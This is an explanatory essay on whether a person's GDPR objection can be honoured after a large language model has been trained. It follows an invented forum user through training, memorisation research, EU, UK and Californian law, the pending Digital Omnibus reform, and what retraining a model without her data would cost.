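# Can an individual's objection be honoured after a large AI model has been trained?

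## What happens to one person's data when a large model is trained?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular data from a machine-learning model after training. Much of the interest in it comes from data protection law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object to an organisation's use of their personal data, and many objections to AI training reach the developer after the model has been trained. An organisation can honour an objection to its use of data in a customer database by deleting the person's row, but a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no rows to delete. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine its outputs. Training adjusts these weights until the model predicts text well.

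Nora Brennan, an invented person, lives in Galway. Over several years she wrote forty posts on a public forum for people with epilepsy. Each post is about 250 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit models process) and is followed by a two-line signature with her full name and email address.

### From the forum to the training set

Most developers do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models are a good guide to what would happen to Nora's posts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes the whole process. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive that copies much of the public web. They filtered out spam, adult content, documents of unusual length and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of these were exact copies of others.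 After removing those copies, near-copies and repeated passages, the team had 9.7 billion documents.

A classifier then scored each document for quality. In an example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the sampling scheme drops the worst 40% of documents and includes the best 5% in the training set seven times. So Nora's posts might be dropped or repeated seven times, depending on how closely they resemble the chat transcripts and question-and-answer threads used as the classifier's examples of good text.

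This cleaning has little to do with privacy. The team did build a filter for personal information, but only for the PDFs in the collection, where it removed 4.9% of the documents that reached it. The step that removes repeated passages looks for stretches of 500 bytes or more, so it can miss a two-line signature. Copies of Nora's posts are now on the forum, in the Common Crawl archive and in the developer's data store. Because the Olmo team publishes its data, anyone who has downloaded it may also have copies.

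### One training step

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Its main training run covered 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, or roughly 690,000 steps. Suppose one of Nora's posts appears in the batch at step 300,000. The post makes up one part in 32,000 of that batch and about one part in 22 billion of the whole run.

At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, so a bad prediction means a high loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The step then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the average loss over the batch:

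θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (average gradient over the batch, computed at θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all 32 billion weights at step t, and η, the learning rate, is a small number. Real training software also blends in gradients from earlier steps. Nora's post contributes a few terms to that average, and these terms change almost every weight by an amount far too small to notice.

Could the developer not store her share of the update and subtract it later? It could, but that would not restore the weights that training without her would have produced. Write δ for the gap between the actual weights and those of an otherwise identical run without her post. Straight after step 300,000, δ is just her share of the update. The next gradient, however, comes from weights that her post has already shifted, so the gap itself changes:

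δ(t+1) ≈ (I − η·H(t)) · δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix and H(t) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Nearly 390,000 such multiplications follow before training ends, each with a matrix of 32 billion rows. Nobody can carry that out exactly. Shrishak, in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a 2024 expert report for the board of EU data protection authorities, lists this dependence of each update on all earlier ones among the main obstacles to erasure. He adds that training is random. Developers shuffle the data and run many processors in parallel, so the same code and the same data can yield different weights on a second run.

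### Why no weight is hers

The arithmetic explains how her influence spreads through the model, and experiments on finished models also suggest that it does. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* that unrelated facts often share the same weights, so attempts to remove one tend to damage others. Even a passage that a model can recite word for word isn't stored in one place. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), reciting it depends on many triggers in the preceding text, and the model's general language ability fills the gaps between them.

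*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that froze parts of a small model and trained the rest on text in which a test sequence kept recurring. In one test, the frozen parts were the attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and the sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples. The model still learned 40 tokens of the sequence on average, about 80% of what it learned when all its weights could change. It had largely reused attention patterns it had already learned from general text.

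Memorisation does seem to be partly localised, though. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) switched off attention heads one at a time and found that some matter much more than others for reciting memorised text. But the important heads overlap heavily across different kinds of text. They seem to support recitation in general, so disabling them would affect more than Nora's data.

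### What the model may still recite

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model assigns them very high probability. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

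Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether models reproduce personal details from their training data. They took 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, and gave models trained on it up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each one. The largest model they tried, Pythia-6.9B, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses and between 3% and 5% of the phone numbers.

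These figures come from a modest sample and from the Pythia models, which date from 2023 and are small by current standards. They may include some guesses, since a model given the name "Nora Brennan" might produce part of her address without having stored it. But each item was tested with only one prompt, and a different prompt might have drawn out more.

How much of Nora's text survives in this form depends mainly on how often it is repeated in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text to which they had added invented biographies, each a set number of times between 0 and 256. With 16 copies in a training set of 100 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion weights supplied a missing detail almost every time if the questioner already knew most of the others. It did much worse when given only the name. The effect was weaker in a training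 set five times larger, because it depends on how often a text appears relative to everything else. Timing also mattered. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had lost them by the end.

If memorisation depended only on relative frequency, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 880 copies in Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion. Nora's signature has forty copies, each used at most seven times, which makes at most 280. This crude comparison probably understates her exposure, because larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. Among the 20 models that Chen and colleagues studied, the memorised share rose steadily with size within each family, though it also differed up to a hundredfold between families, largely because of their training data. Near-copies also count, so every forum member who quoted Nora added to the repetition. *Beyond the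 Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes evidence that models assemble memorised text from partly overlapping passages.

The effect of rarity on memorisation is less clear. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts early attacks that extracted rare and sensitive passages, and languages with less training text tend to show more memorisation than similar languages with more. But Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* that models most readily memorise simple, predictable texts. Chen and colleagues likewise found that memorised sequences are mostly made of common tokens, with some rare exceptions that look close to chance. The best reading is probably that a model is less likely to memorise an unusual string, but if it does produce Nora's email address in full,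 it is unlikely to have composed it from general knowledge.

The trained model will not be able to recite most of her forty posts. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, cites attempts to tell from the Pythia models' behaviour whether they had trained on a given text. These attempts did barely better than guessing, which suggests that most sequences leave no detectable trace, even though they contributed to the gradients that updated the model.

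### The model's descendants

Training often continues after the first finished model. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs further on selected data and then turned it into separate versions for reasoning, chat and research. Outsiders can do the same with any model whose weights they can download. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced which models derive from which on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of February 2026. They counted 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned ones (trained further on new data), 270,177 adapters (small add-on modules), 124,908 quantised copies (the same weights at lower precision) and 14,455 mergers of several models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models alone. All these derivatives start from weights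 that somebody else trained. If Nora's posts helped to shape those weights, correcting the original model later does not change the models already derived from it.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", passes on less memorised text. Borkar and colleagues trained a teacher, a student and an ordinary small model on the same million texts. The student memorised 0.07% of them, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the teacher 0.33%. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student memorised 18. A student that learns from the teacher's written answers, rather than from its full table of probabilities, picks up about 2.7 times as many of these texts. These counts cover only verbatim recitation, so they could miss fainter kinds of influence that pass from teacher to student.

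### Four things Nora might want

Suppose Nora now objects. She could mean any of four things:

- *Exclusion*: the developer leaves her posts out of the models it trains from now on.
- *Deletion*: the developer erases her posts from its stored dataset.
- *Suppression*: the present model stops producing her personal data.
- *Removal*: the present weights become what they would have been without her posts.

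A developer can do any one of these without doing the others. Deletion does not ensure exclusion, because the next crawl of the forum will collect the posts again unless the developer keeps some record of what to skip. Deletion also leaves the weights unchanged. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that erasing a source record does not show that its influence has gone from whatever the developer built with it.

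People often confuse suppression with removal. The simplest form of suppression is an output filter, a rule or classifier that blocks certain answers without changing the model's weights. Other forms do change the weights. Ha and colleagues trained models on about ten made-up statements per person, so that a question about someone's birthday brings up a plausible false date instead of the true one. Nora might be content with that, or she might object to a chatbot telling strangers false things about her. In either case it would not be removal, because the new weights would differ from those that training without her data would have produced. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim to suppress or remove, and reports growing evidence that many methods designed for removal only suppress in practice.

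### The model without her

Removal needs a standard of comparison. Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, the records to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The reference model is the one that training from scratch on the retain set alone would have produced. Because training is random, there is no single reference model to match number for number, only a range of possible ones, some likelier than others. Exact unlearning is therefore any procedure whose result has the same probability distribution as the reference model. In symbols, with A for the training procedure, D for all the data, F for the forget set, R for the retain set and U for the unlearning procedure:

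P[ U(A(D), F) ∈ S ] = P[ A(R) ∈ S ] for every set S of possible weights

This is a strict condition. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can give the same answers as the reference model to a list of test questions and still not meet it.

The condition also applies to records rather than to Nora herself, so someone has to decide which records go into the forget set. Her forty posts clearly belong there. It is less clear whether to include a reply that quotes one of them in full, or a thread in which a friend mentions her diagnosis and email address. If those stay in the retain set, the reference model has trained on them and may reproduce them. Even a perfect removal of her own posts could then leave the model giving out her address, in which case suppression would do more for her than removal.

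A developer can try to remove the influence of one person's data from a trained model in four ways. Retraining discards the model's weights and trains again without that person's data. Sharded training must be set up in advance, with separate parts of the model trained on separate slices of the data, so that the developer only has to retrain the part that used the person's data. Certified removal updates the existing weights and provides a mathematical bound on how far the result can differ from a model retrained without the data. Approximate unlearning trains the existing model further until it behaves as if it had never seen the data, but provides no such bound.

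## What does the law expect when someone objects?

The GDPR, which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not mention unlearning or retraining, so the developer has to work out how to respect those rights. The developer is the controller here, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. What Nora can demand from it depends on a few articles that legislators wrote before large language models existed.

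### The right to object

A developer that scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people whose words it copies, so asking for their consent is impractical. Most private developers rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground that allows processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the developer's. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, put its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) out for consultation in July. In the draft, it accepts that legitimate interest is the realistic option.

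Under Article 21(1), anyone whose data a controller processes on this ground can object "at any time", so an objection after training is not too late. Nora has to give grounds relating to her particular situation, so a general dislike of AI companies would probably not be enough. In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), the French authority, the CNIL, gives the examples of compromising photographs in a dataset and statements that someone posted online as a minor. Nora could say that her posts tie a diagnosis to her full name and that an employer might find them.

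The burden then passes to the developer. It must stop processing her data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. (Objections to direct marketing are simpler: Article 21(2) and (3) require no reasons and allow no weighing.)

For future models, the developer has a weak case, because Nora's forty posts are a minute share of the training data and any model can be trained without them. For the existing model, it would have to argue that stopping would mean retraining or withdrawing the model. Whether that counts is debatable, since Article 21 refers to grounds *for the processing*, and the burden of ending an activity is not obviously a reason to continue it.

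The article also requires the developer to "no longer process" the data after an objection, but training is over by the time Nora writes. If storing and running the model also count as processing her data, her objection applies to the model. If not, it applies to the stored dataset, future training and any answers in which her data appear.

### From objection to erasure

Article 17(1)(c) adds a duty to erase a person's data on request after they object under Article 21(1), if the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds for the processing. The weighing exercise must therefore be decided in Nora's favour before she can demand erasure on this basis.

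Article 17(1)(d) requires a controller to erase data it processed unlawfully, and the person does not have to show a special personal situation. This may be Nora's better argument, because her posts are about epilepsy and Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and a developer would say that posts on an open forum qualify. That is plausible for her own posts, but it does not work for the thread in which a friend mentioned her diagnosis, because Nora did not publish that.

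Article 17(3) exempts some processing from the duty to erase, including scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, so a non-profit research institute might have a defence that a company lacks. Article 19 requires the controller to tell recipients of the data about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends that anyone who shares a dataset log the downloads and include in the licence a duty to pass on objections. Without such a log, the developer of an open dataset has no practical way to reach the people who copied Nora's posts.

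### Finding Nora, and answering in time

The developer may reply that it cannot tell which data are hers. Under Article 11, a controller need not keep extra information merely to identify people. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, Articles 15 to 20, which include the right to erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies enough information to identify them.

Although Article 21, the right to object, is not on that list, a developer that cannot identify the objector can still refuse the objection. Article 12(2) lets a controller in this position refuse requests under Articles 15 to 22.

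This is a small obstacle for the stored dataset. Nora can supply her name, her email address and links to her posts, and a text search will find them, along with any reply that quotes her signature. Identifying her data in the weights is harder, and the CNIL expects that developers will usually be able to show that current techniques cannot do it. It still recommends that they prepare a set of queries to test what a generative model has memorised about someone. Nora can help by supplying the text that came just before her signature, which is the kind of prompt that Subramani and colleagues used. If the test finds nothing but the developer cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL advises the developer to tell her so.

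Under Article 12(3), the developer has one month to tell Nora what it has done. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell her about the delay within the first month and explain why. If it refuses, it must tell her within one month, give its reasons and explain how she can complain.

The following table shows how far the rights reach when the developer has no good defence and can identify Nora.

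| | Exclusion from future models | Deletion from the dataset | Suppression in outputs | Removal from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21(1), objection | Yes | Yes, since storage is processing | Yes, where outputs contain her data | Only if the weights contain her data |
| Article 17(1)(c), erasure after an objection | No | Yes | No | Only if the weights contain her data |
| Article 17(1)(d), erasure of unlawfully processed data | No | Yes | No | Only if the weights contain her data |

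Article 11 can defeat any of these claims where Nora is unidentifiable, and Article 12(3) sets the same deadline for all of them.

Even in the last column, the legal duty differs from removal as researchers define it. Article 17 concerns personal data, while the researchers' definition concerns influence on the weights, which is broader. A model from which nobody can extract anything about Nora might satisfy the article even though her data still affects its weights. But a perfect copy of the reference model might fail because of the friend's thread.

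### Do weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that these models do not store personal data. Training software cuts a name like "Nora Brennan" into fragments, called tokens, and the model stores numbers describing how tokens relate to one another. In the commissioner's view, neither the tokens nor the numbers identify anyone, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data in the hands of someone who can link it to a person. The commissioner accepted that models sometimes repeat training text, but said that extracting it on purpose may take disproportionate effort.

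It followed that storing a model is not processing of personal data, that people have rights over what goes into and comes out of an AI system but not over the model inside it, and that a company can lawfully use a model even if somebody else broke the law in training it. On this view, Nora could get exclusion, deletion and suppression, but would have no claim to removal.

The argument from fragments would wrongly exempt a zipped list of patients, which contains no readable names but is still personal data. The test seems to be whether people can recover the information with reasonable effort, and they can recover some of it from a model. But the Hamburg conclusion may well be right for most training text, including most of Nora's posts, because no known method recovers it from the weights.

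In December 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which sets out when a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or not, by querying it. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, and the developer has to document its tests. The standard will be harder to meet for a model with public weights than for one behind a company's interface, because outsiders can attack the weights directly.

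Many large models would probably fail the test, given how often models reproduce email addresses. Some lawyers go further, and PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* (2026) mentions University of Tübingen research that found large language models to be personal data because they memorise training text. But failing the test only means the GDPR applies to the model. Nora's right to erasure concerns data about her, and a model that has memorised other people's addresses may contain no data about her.

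In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court considered the same technical question under copyright law. GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which OpenAI's models had output largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models' parameters (another word for weights) contained the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction in the legal sense even though the lyrics were held as probabilities spread over many numbers.

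That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg thesis, but it doesn't settle Nora's case. The judgment comes from a court of first instance and does not interpret the GDPR. Popular lyrics also appear many times on the web, so a model is much more likely to memorise them than a forum post. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The two courts considered different evidence and different statutes, so neither ruling supports a general statement that weights do or do not contain training data.

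Under Opinion 28/2024, an authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If that erasure is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission has already used this remedy in several settlements. These powers apply only to unlawful training, however, and an authority would struggle to justify destroying a model because its developer mishandled forty posts. If the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the Board considers that the earlier illegality should not affect the model's later use.

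### What regulators ask for in practice

In paragraph 60 of its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB acknowledges that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a model after training. It lists this difficulty among the consequences for the people concerned, and the greater those consequences are, the harder it is for a developer to rely on legitimate interest. So if Nora's data is hard to delete from the model, that counts against the developer when an authority asks whether the scraping was lawful.

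The developer can improve its position with mitigating measures, which are safeguards beyond what the GDPR already requires. Paragraph 66(f) mentions a "discretionary and prior right to object". The discretion appears to belong to the individual, who can object without giving reasons, and before the developer collects or uses her data. The Board suggests an opt-out list on which people enter the details that identify them on particular websites. This is one measure among several, so a developer could leave it out and rely on others.

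An early objection would give Nora most of what she wants, but she has to know to make one. Under the draft, a public notice can be enough if writing to people individually would take disproportionate effort. One of its examples is a dataset scraped from social media and discussion forums over twenty years, without direct identifiers, where the developer may just publish the information. In another, a developer fine-tunes a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it can see, and must inform each of them. Nora could therefore expect an email if someone trained a model on the epilepsy forum alone, but if the forum is one site among millions in a general crawl, she probably has to come across the notice herself.

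The draft sets out a sequence of duties for developers who unintentionally collect health data or other special categories of data. They should filter before collection and delete such data from the dataset when they find them, including when someone like Nora gives a plausible indication that they are there. They should also test the model and put output filters on the system. If sensitive data still appear in an answer, they should block them immediately. The Board mentions unlearning only for the longer term. If an algorithm could one day *guarantee* deletion, it "may provide an alternative to output filters or retraining".

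Critics think this gives filters too much credit. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that a safeguard belongs in the balancing test because it reduces the interference with people's rights, and that an output filter does not reduce it, since the data remain in the weights and are only kept out of the outputs. In its view, counting filters means weighing the processing against the developer's effort rather than the effect on individuals.

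The criticism is strongest for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. It is weaker for a chatbot that people can only reach through a company's service. Much of the harm Nora fears would come from a stranger reading about her diagnosis, and a working filter makes that less likely. The criticism also assumes that the weights contain her data. If they don't, the filter has little to block and the criticism no longer applies.

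The CNIL's guidance of July 2024 is more demanding on paper. Where the GDPR applies to a model and the developer still has the training data, the CNIL says the developer should consider retraining the model unless this would be disproportionate to its own rights, in particular its freedom to conduct a business. This test takes the cost of compliance into account, despite the wording of Article 21. Whether retraining is proportionate depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what would happen if the model disclosed them. A person whose medical history is in the training data therefore has a stronger case than someone whose product review is.

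The CNIL also suggests retraining periodically, so that one run can deal with many objections, and using the two-month extension to do so. The developer should then give its users the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. This might suit a company that retrains a small model every quarter, but a developer that trains a large model once a year would need extra runs to meet the three-month limit. The CNIL was more lenient when it announced its final recommendations in February 2025, accepting that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify a refusal.

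The CNIL recommends leaving a reasonable time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while deletion is still easy.

### The pending reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88c would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The article also calls for safeguards, including "an unconditional right to object". The wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February.

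For Nora, this would remove both hurdles in Article 21(1). She would not need to describe her situation, and the developer could not refuse by citing compelling grounds. But the proposal is unclear on three points. A Council of the EU working paper describes the safeguards as a non-exhaustive list, and the draft introduces them with "such as", so a developer might argue that the right is only an example of a possible safeguard. Article 17(1)(c) refers only to objections under Article 21, so an objection under Article 88c would not clearly lead to erasure. The proposal also does not explain what "unconditional" means for a model that already exists.

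In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted in February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the unconditional right to object but wanted it in Article 21 itself. They also asked legislators to ensure that people are told about the right, where possible, well before processing starts, because removing data that a model has retained may be technically difficult. They considered the rest of Article 88c unnecessary, since developers can already rely on legitimate interest if they pass the usual test.

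The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) was more worried, warning that people could read the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data for AI is lawful, which could make the right to object ineffective. If the right were unconditional, this presumption would do little harm to someone who objects in time. It would do more harm if the developer could still weigh its interests against hers.

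The member states moved in that direction when the Council, which represents them, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, the provision is now Article 88bis and refers to the existing duties in Articles 21 and 24. Article 24 is the general obligation to take measures to comply with the GDPR. noyb argues that these duties would apply anyway, so the reference adds no protection.

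Cornelißen's slightly more generous reading in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) is that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Article 21(1) now covers only legitimate interest and tasks in the public interest, so the change could help people whose data a company uses under a contract. Nora's developer already relies on legitimate interest, so she would have the same right as today, with the same weighing.

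The reform would formally recognise suppression in law for sensitive data. Under the Council's position, as Cornelißen summarises it, a company that finds health data in its training material must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. The February draft set a lower threshold, under which it was enough that deletion would take disproportionate effort. A recital gave the example of memorised data that the developer would have to re-engineer the model to remove. The EDPB and EDPS broadly accepted such an exception but wanted the developer to document its efforts properly, taking account of the state of the art. If such a rule passes, a developer could answer a request about Nora's epilepsy with a filter, provided it can show why it could not remove the data.

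None of this is law yet. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can only start after that, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Parliament looks divided. In *Ranking* (2026), noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. It scored the centre-right European People's Party as the group keenest to loosen protections, and the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left as clearly on the other side. Because noyb is a campaign group and its grades cover far more than AI training, they are a poor guide to whether the unconditional right will return.

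### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU, and its versions of Articles 11, 12, 17 and 21 remain close to the originals. EDPB opinions do not bind the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The Office's guidance on AI, first published in 2020, says that where a model itself contains personal data, a request for erasure may require the organisation to retrain or delete it. It adds that this should not be prohibitively expensive for an organisation with a well-run system for managing models. That assumption was reasonable for the fairly small models most organisations used at the time, but it is hard to apply to a large language model.

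California's legislation comes closer than the EU's to answering whether model weights can contain personal information. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This is nearly the opposite of the Hamburg thesis and, like the Board's test, depends on what the system can output.

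But the rights attached to that definition are narrower. Californians have no general right to object to processing. They can ask a business to delete personal information, but only what it collected *from* them, and the Act does not protect information that people made available to the general public themselves. A Californian with forty posts on an open forum would therefore have little recourse against a company that scraped them. She would have a much stronger case if the company had trained on her private conversations with its chatbot.

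## What would it cost to retrain the model without the person's data?

Retraining is the most direct of the four methods. The developer finds and deletes every record in the forget set, trains a new model from scratch on the retain set, and replaces the old model with the new one. The new model is a reference model by definition, so nobody has to prove that it resembles one. Shrishak considers retraining an effective way to implement the right to erasure, and a practical one for small models. He adds that the developer must have kept its training data.

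### Finding her records

Nora's forty posts are easy to find because each ends with her name and email address. The rest of the forget set is harder to find. Another member may have written about "the woman from Galway who had a seizure at her sister's wedding", which identifies Nora to people who know her but gives the developer nothing to search for. Others may have quoted her without the signature. A search for her name would also turn up other women called Nora Brennan. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set chosen for convenience can omit records that contributed to what the model learned.

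*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; shorter version at the NeurIPS conference, 2025), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, shows that the limits of a forget set are just as unclear for photographs. If a woman asks a developer to delete pictures of her, should it delete only those that show her alone, or also family photos and pictures with her in the background?

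Cleaning the data again can undo a deletion. If the developer deletes Nora's post from the raw crawl and then removes duplicates again, a copy from another site that the developer discarded the first time can end up in the training set. The developer can avoid this by deleting the post from the finished training set instead, or by finding and deleting every copy in the raw crawl.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model retrained without a passage can still reproduce it when near-copies remain in the training data. The team trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Given the first 25 tokens of each document, the model produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. The team then deleted every word-for-word copy of these passages and trained a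 second model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Every one of these that the team looked up had near-copies in the training data.

A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, reduced the share to about 1%, and what remained was mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also discarded 31% of the training data. Nora's posts would trigger far fewer deletions than the 151,598 passages did, though they too contain phrases that are common on the web, like "I went to the doctor".

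The 40% probably overstates the problem for personal text. Many of the surviving passages were templates, such as the standard opening of a surname-history page. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, also found that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate. Nora's signature is more like a template than her posts, so it is most likely to survive an incomplete deletion.

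Liu and colleagues also trained existing models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a single text. Even with half the tokens replaced at random, a model with 500 million weights learned to reproduce the original word for word. Training on 25-token excerpts padded with random text mostly failed to have this effect. A forum post is unlikely to exist in 2,000 versions, but the result suggests that the developer should worry more about inexact full-length copies than about single-sentence quotations.

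### Running the training again

Each stage of training starts from the weights that the previous stage produced, so the developer has to repeat all of them. Ettinger and colleagues report the time for the larger Olmo 3 model on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The base model took about 47 days, and turning it into a reasoning model took another 9. They price a chip-hour at $2:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

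This covers crashes and testing but very little research, which the developer wouldn't have to repeat. Research is usually the larger expense. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models.

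Retraining one model does not remove the person's data from the other models in its family. The Olmo team trained its reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which would cost about $230,000 at the same price. The team also trained a 7-billion-weight model on the same collection of web text, and repeating that model's main training run at the reported speed would cost about $430,000.

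The developer could start from a copy of the weights saved before the model first saw Nora's posts, but this would save very little. If her forty posts are scattered at random through the training run, the first will appear, on average, about 2% of the way in. Redoing part of the training is worthwhile only if the developer arranged the data for it in advance.

The later stages can also bring some of her influence back. Part of the Olmo team's material for these stages is synthetic text written by other models. If one of those models trained on the epilepsy forum, the new model learns from the forum indirectly. Distillation experiments by Borkar and colleagues suggest that very little verbatim text would return this way.

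### Replacing the old model

A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone. It also has to check the rest of the system, because the same information may remain in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, as Xu and colleagues point out.

A developer can't recall weights it has made public. The Olmo team has published its final models and all the intermediate versions, and anyone who downloaded them can keep using them. The developer can ask these people to switch to the retrained model, but Xu and colleagues note that an outside party's acknowledgement doesn't prove that it removed anything.

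Even when a developer keeps a model's weights secret, others can use the model's outputs to train models the developer doesn't control. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, known as distillation. Anthropic cannot retrain any models MiniMax built from those exchanges.

### The cost per person

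Published training costs vary widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the cost of fully training a fairly small model at about €500,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $5.6 million for DeepSeek V3, a much larger Chinese model. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion weights trained in Switzerland, estimates that the main training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $17.7 million. The chips would use roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

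Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their costs, but outsiders can estimate them from the amount of computation. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Denain and Wu use this conversion:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

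Training Grok 4 comes to about 400 million chip-hours, or $800 million, using their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a utilisation of 35% (the top of their range for pretraining) and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. These spread the cost of the hardware over its useful life instead of assuming a rental price, and they put the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The table uses $500 million as a round figure for a frontier model.

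| Model | Nora's request alone | Per person, 1,000 requests together | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | $2.75 million | $2,750 | 56 days |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | $17.7 million | $17,700 | About 90 days, before later stages |
| Frontier model | $500 million | $500,000 | Weeks or months |

If the developer waits until its next scheduled training run to honour the requests, the requests add no training cost, because it would have paid for that run anyway. It only has to find and delete the records.

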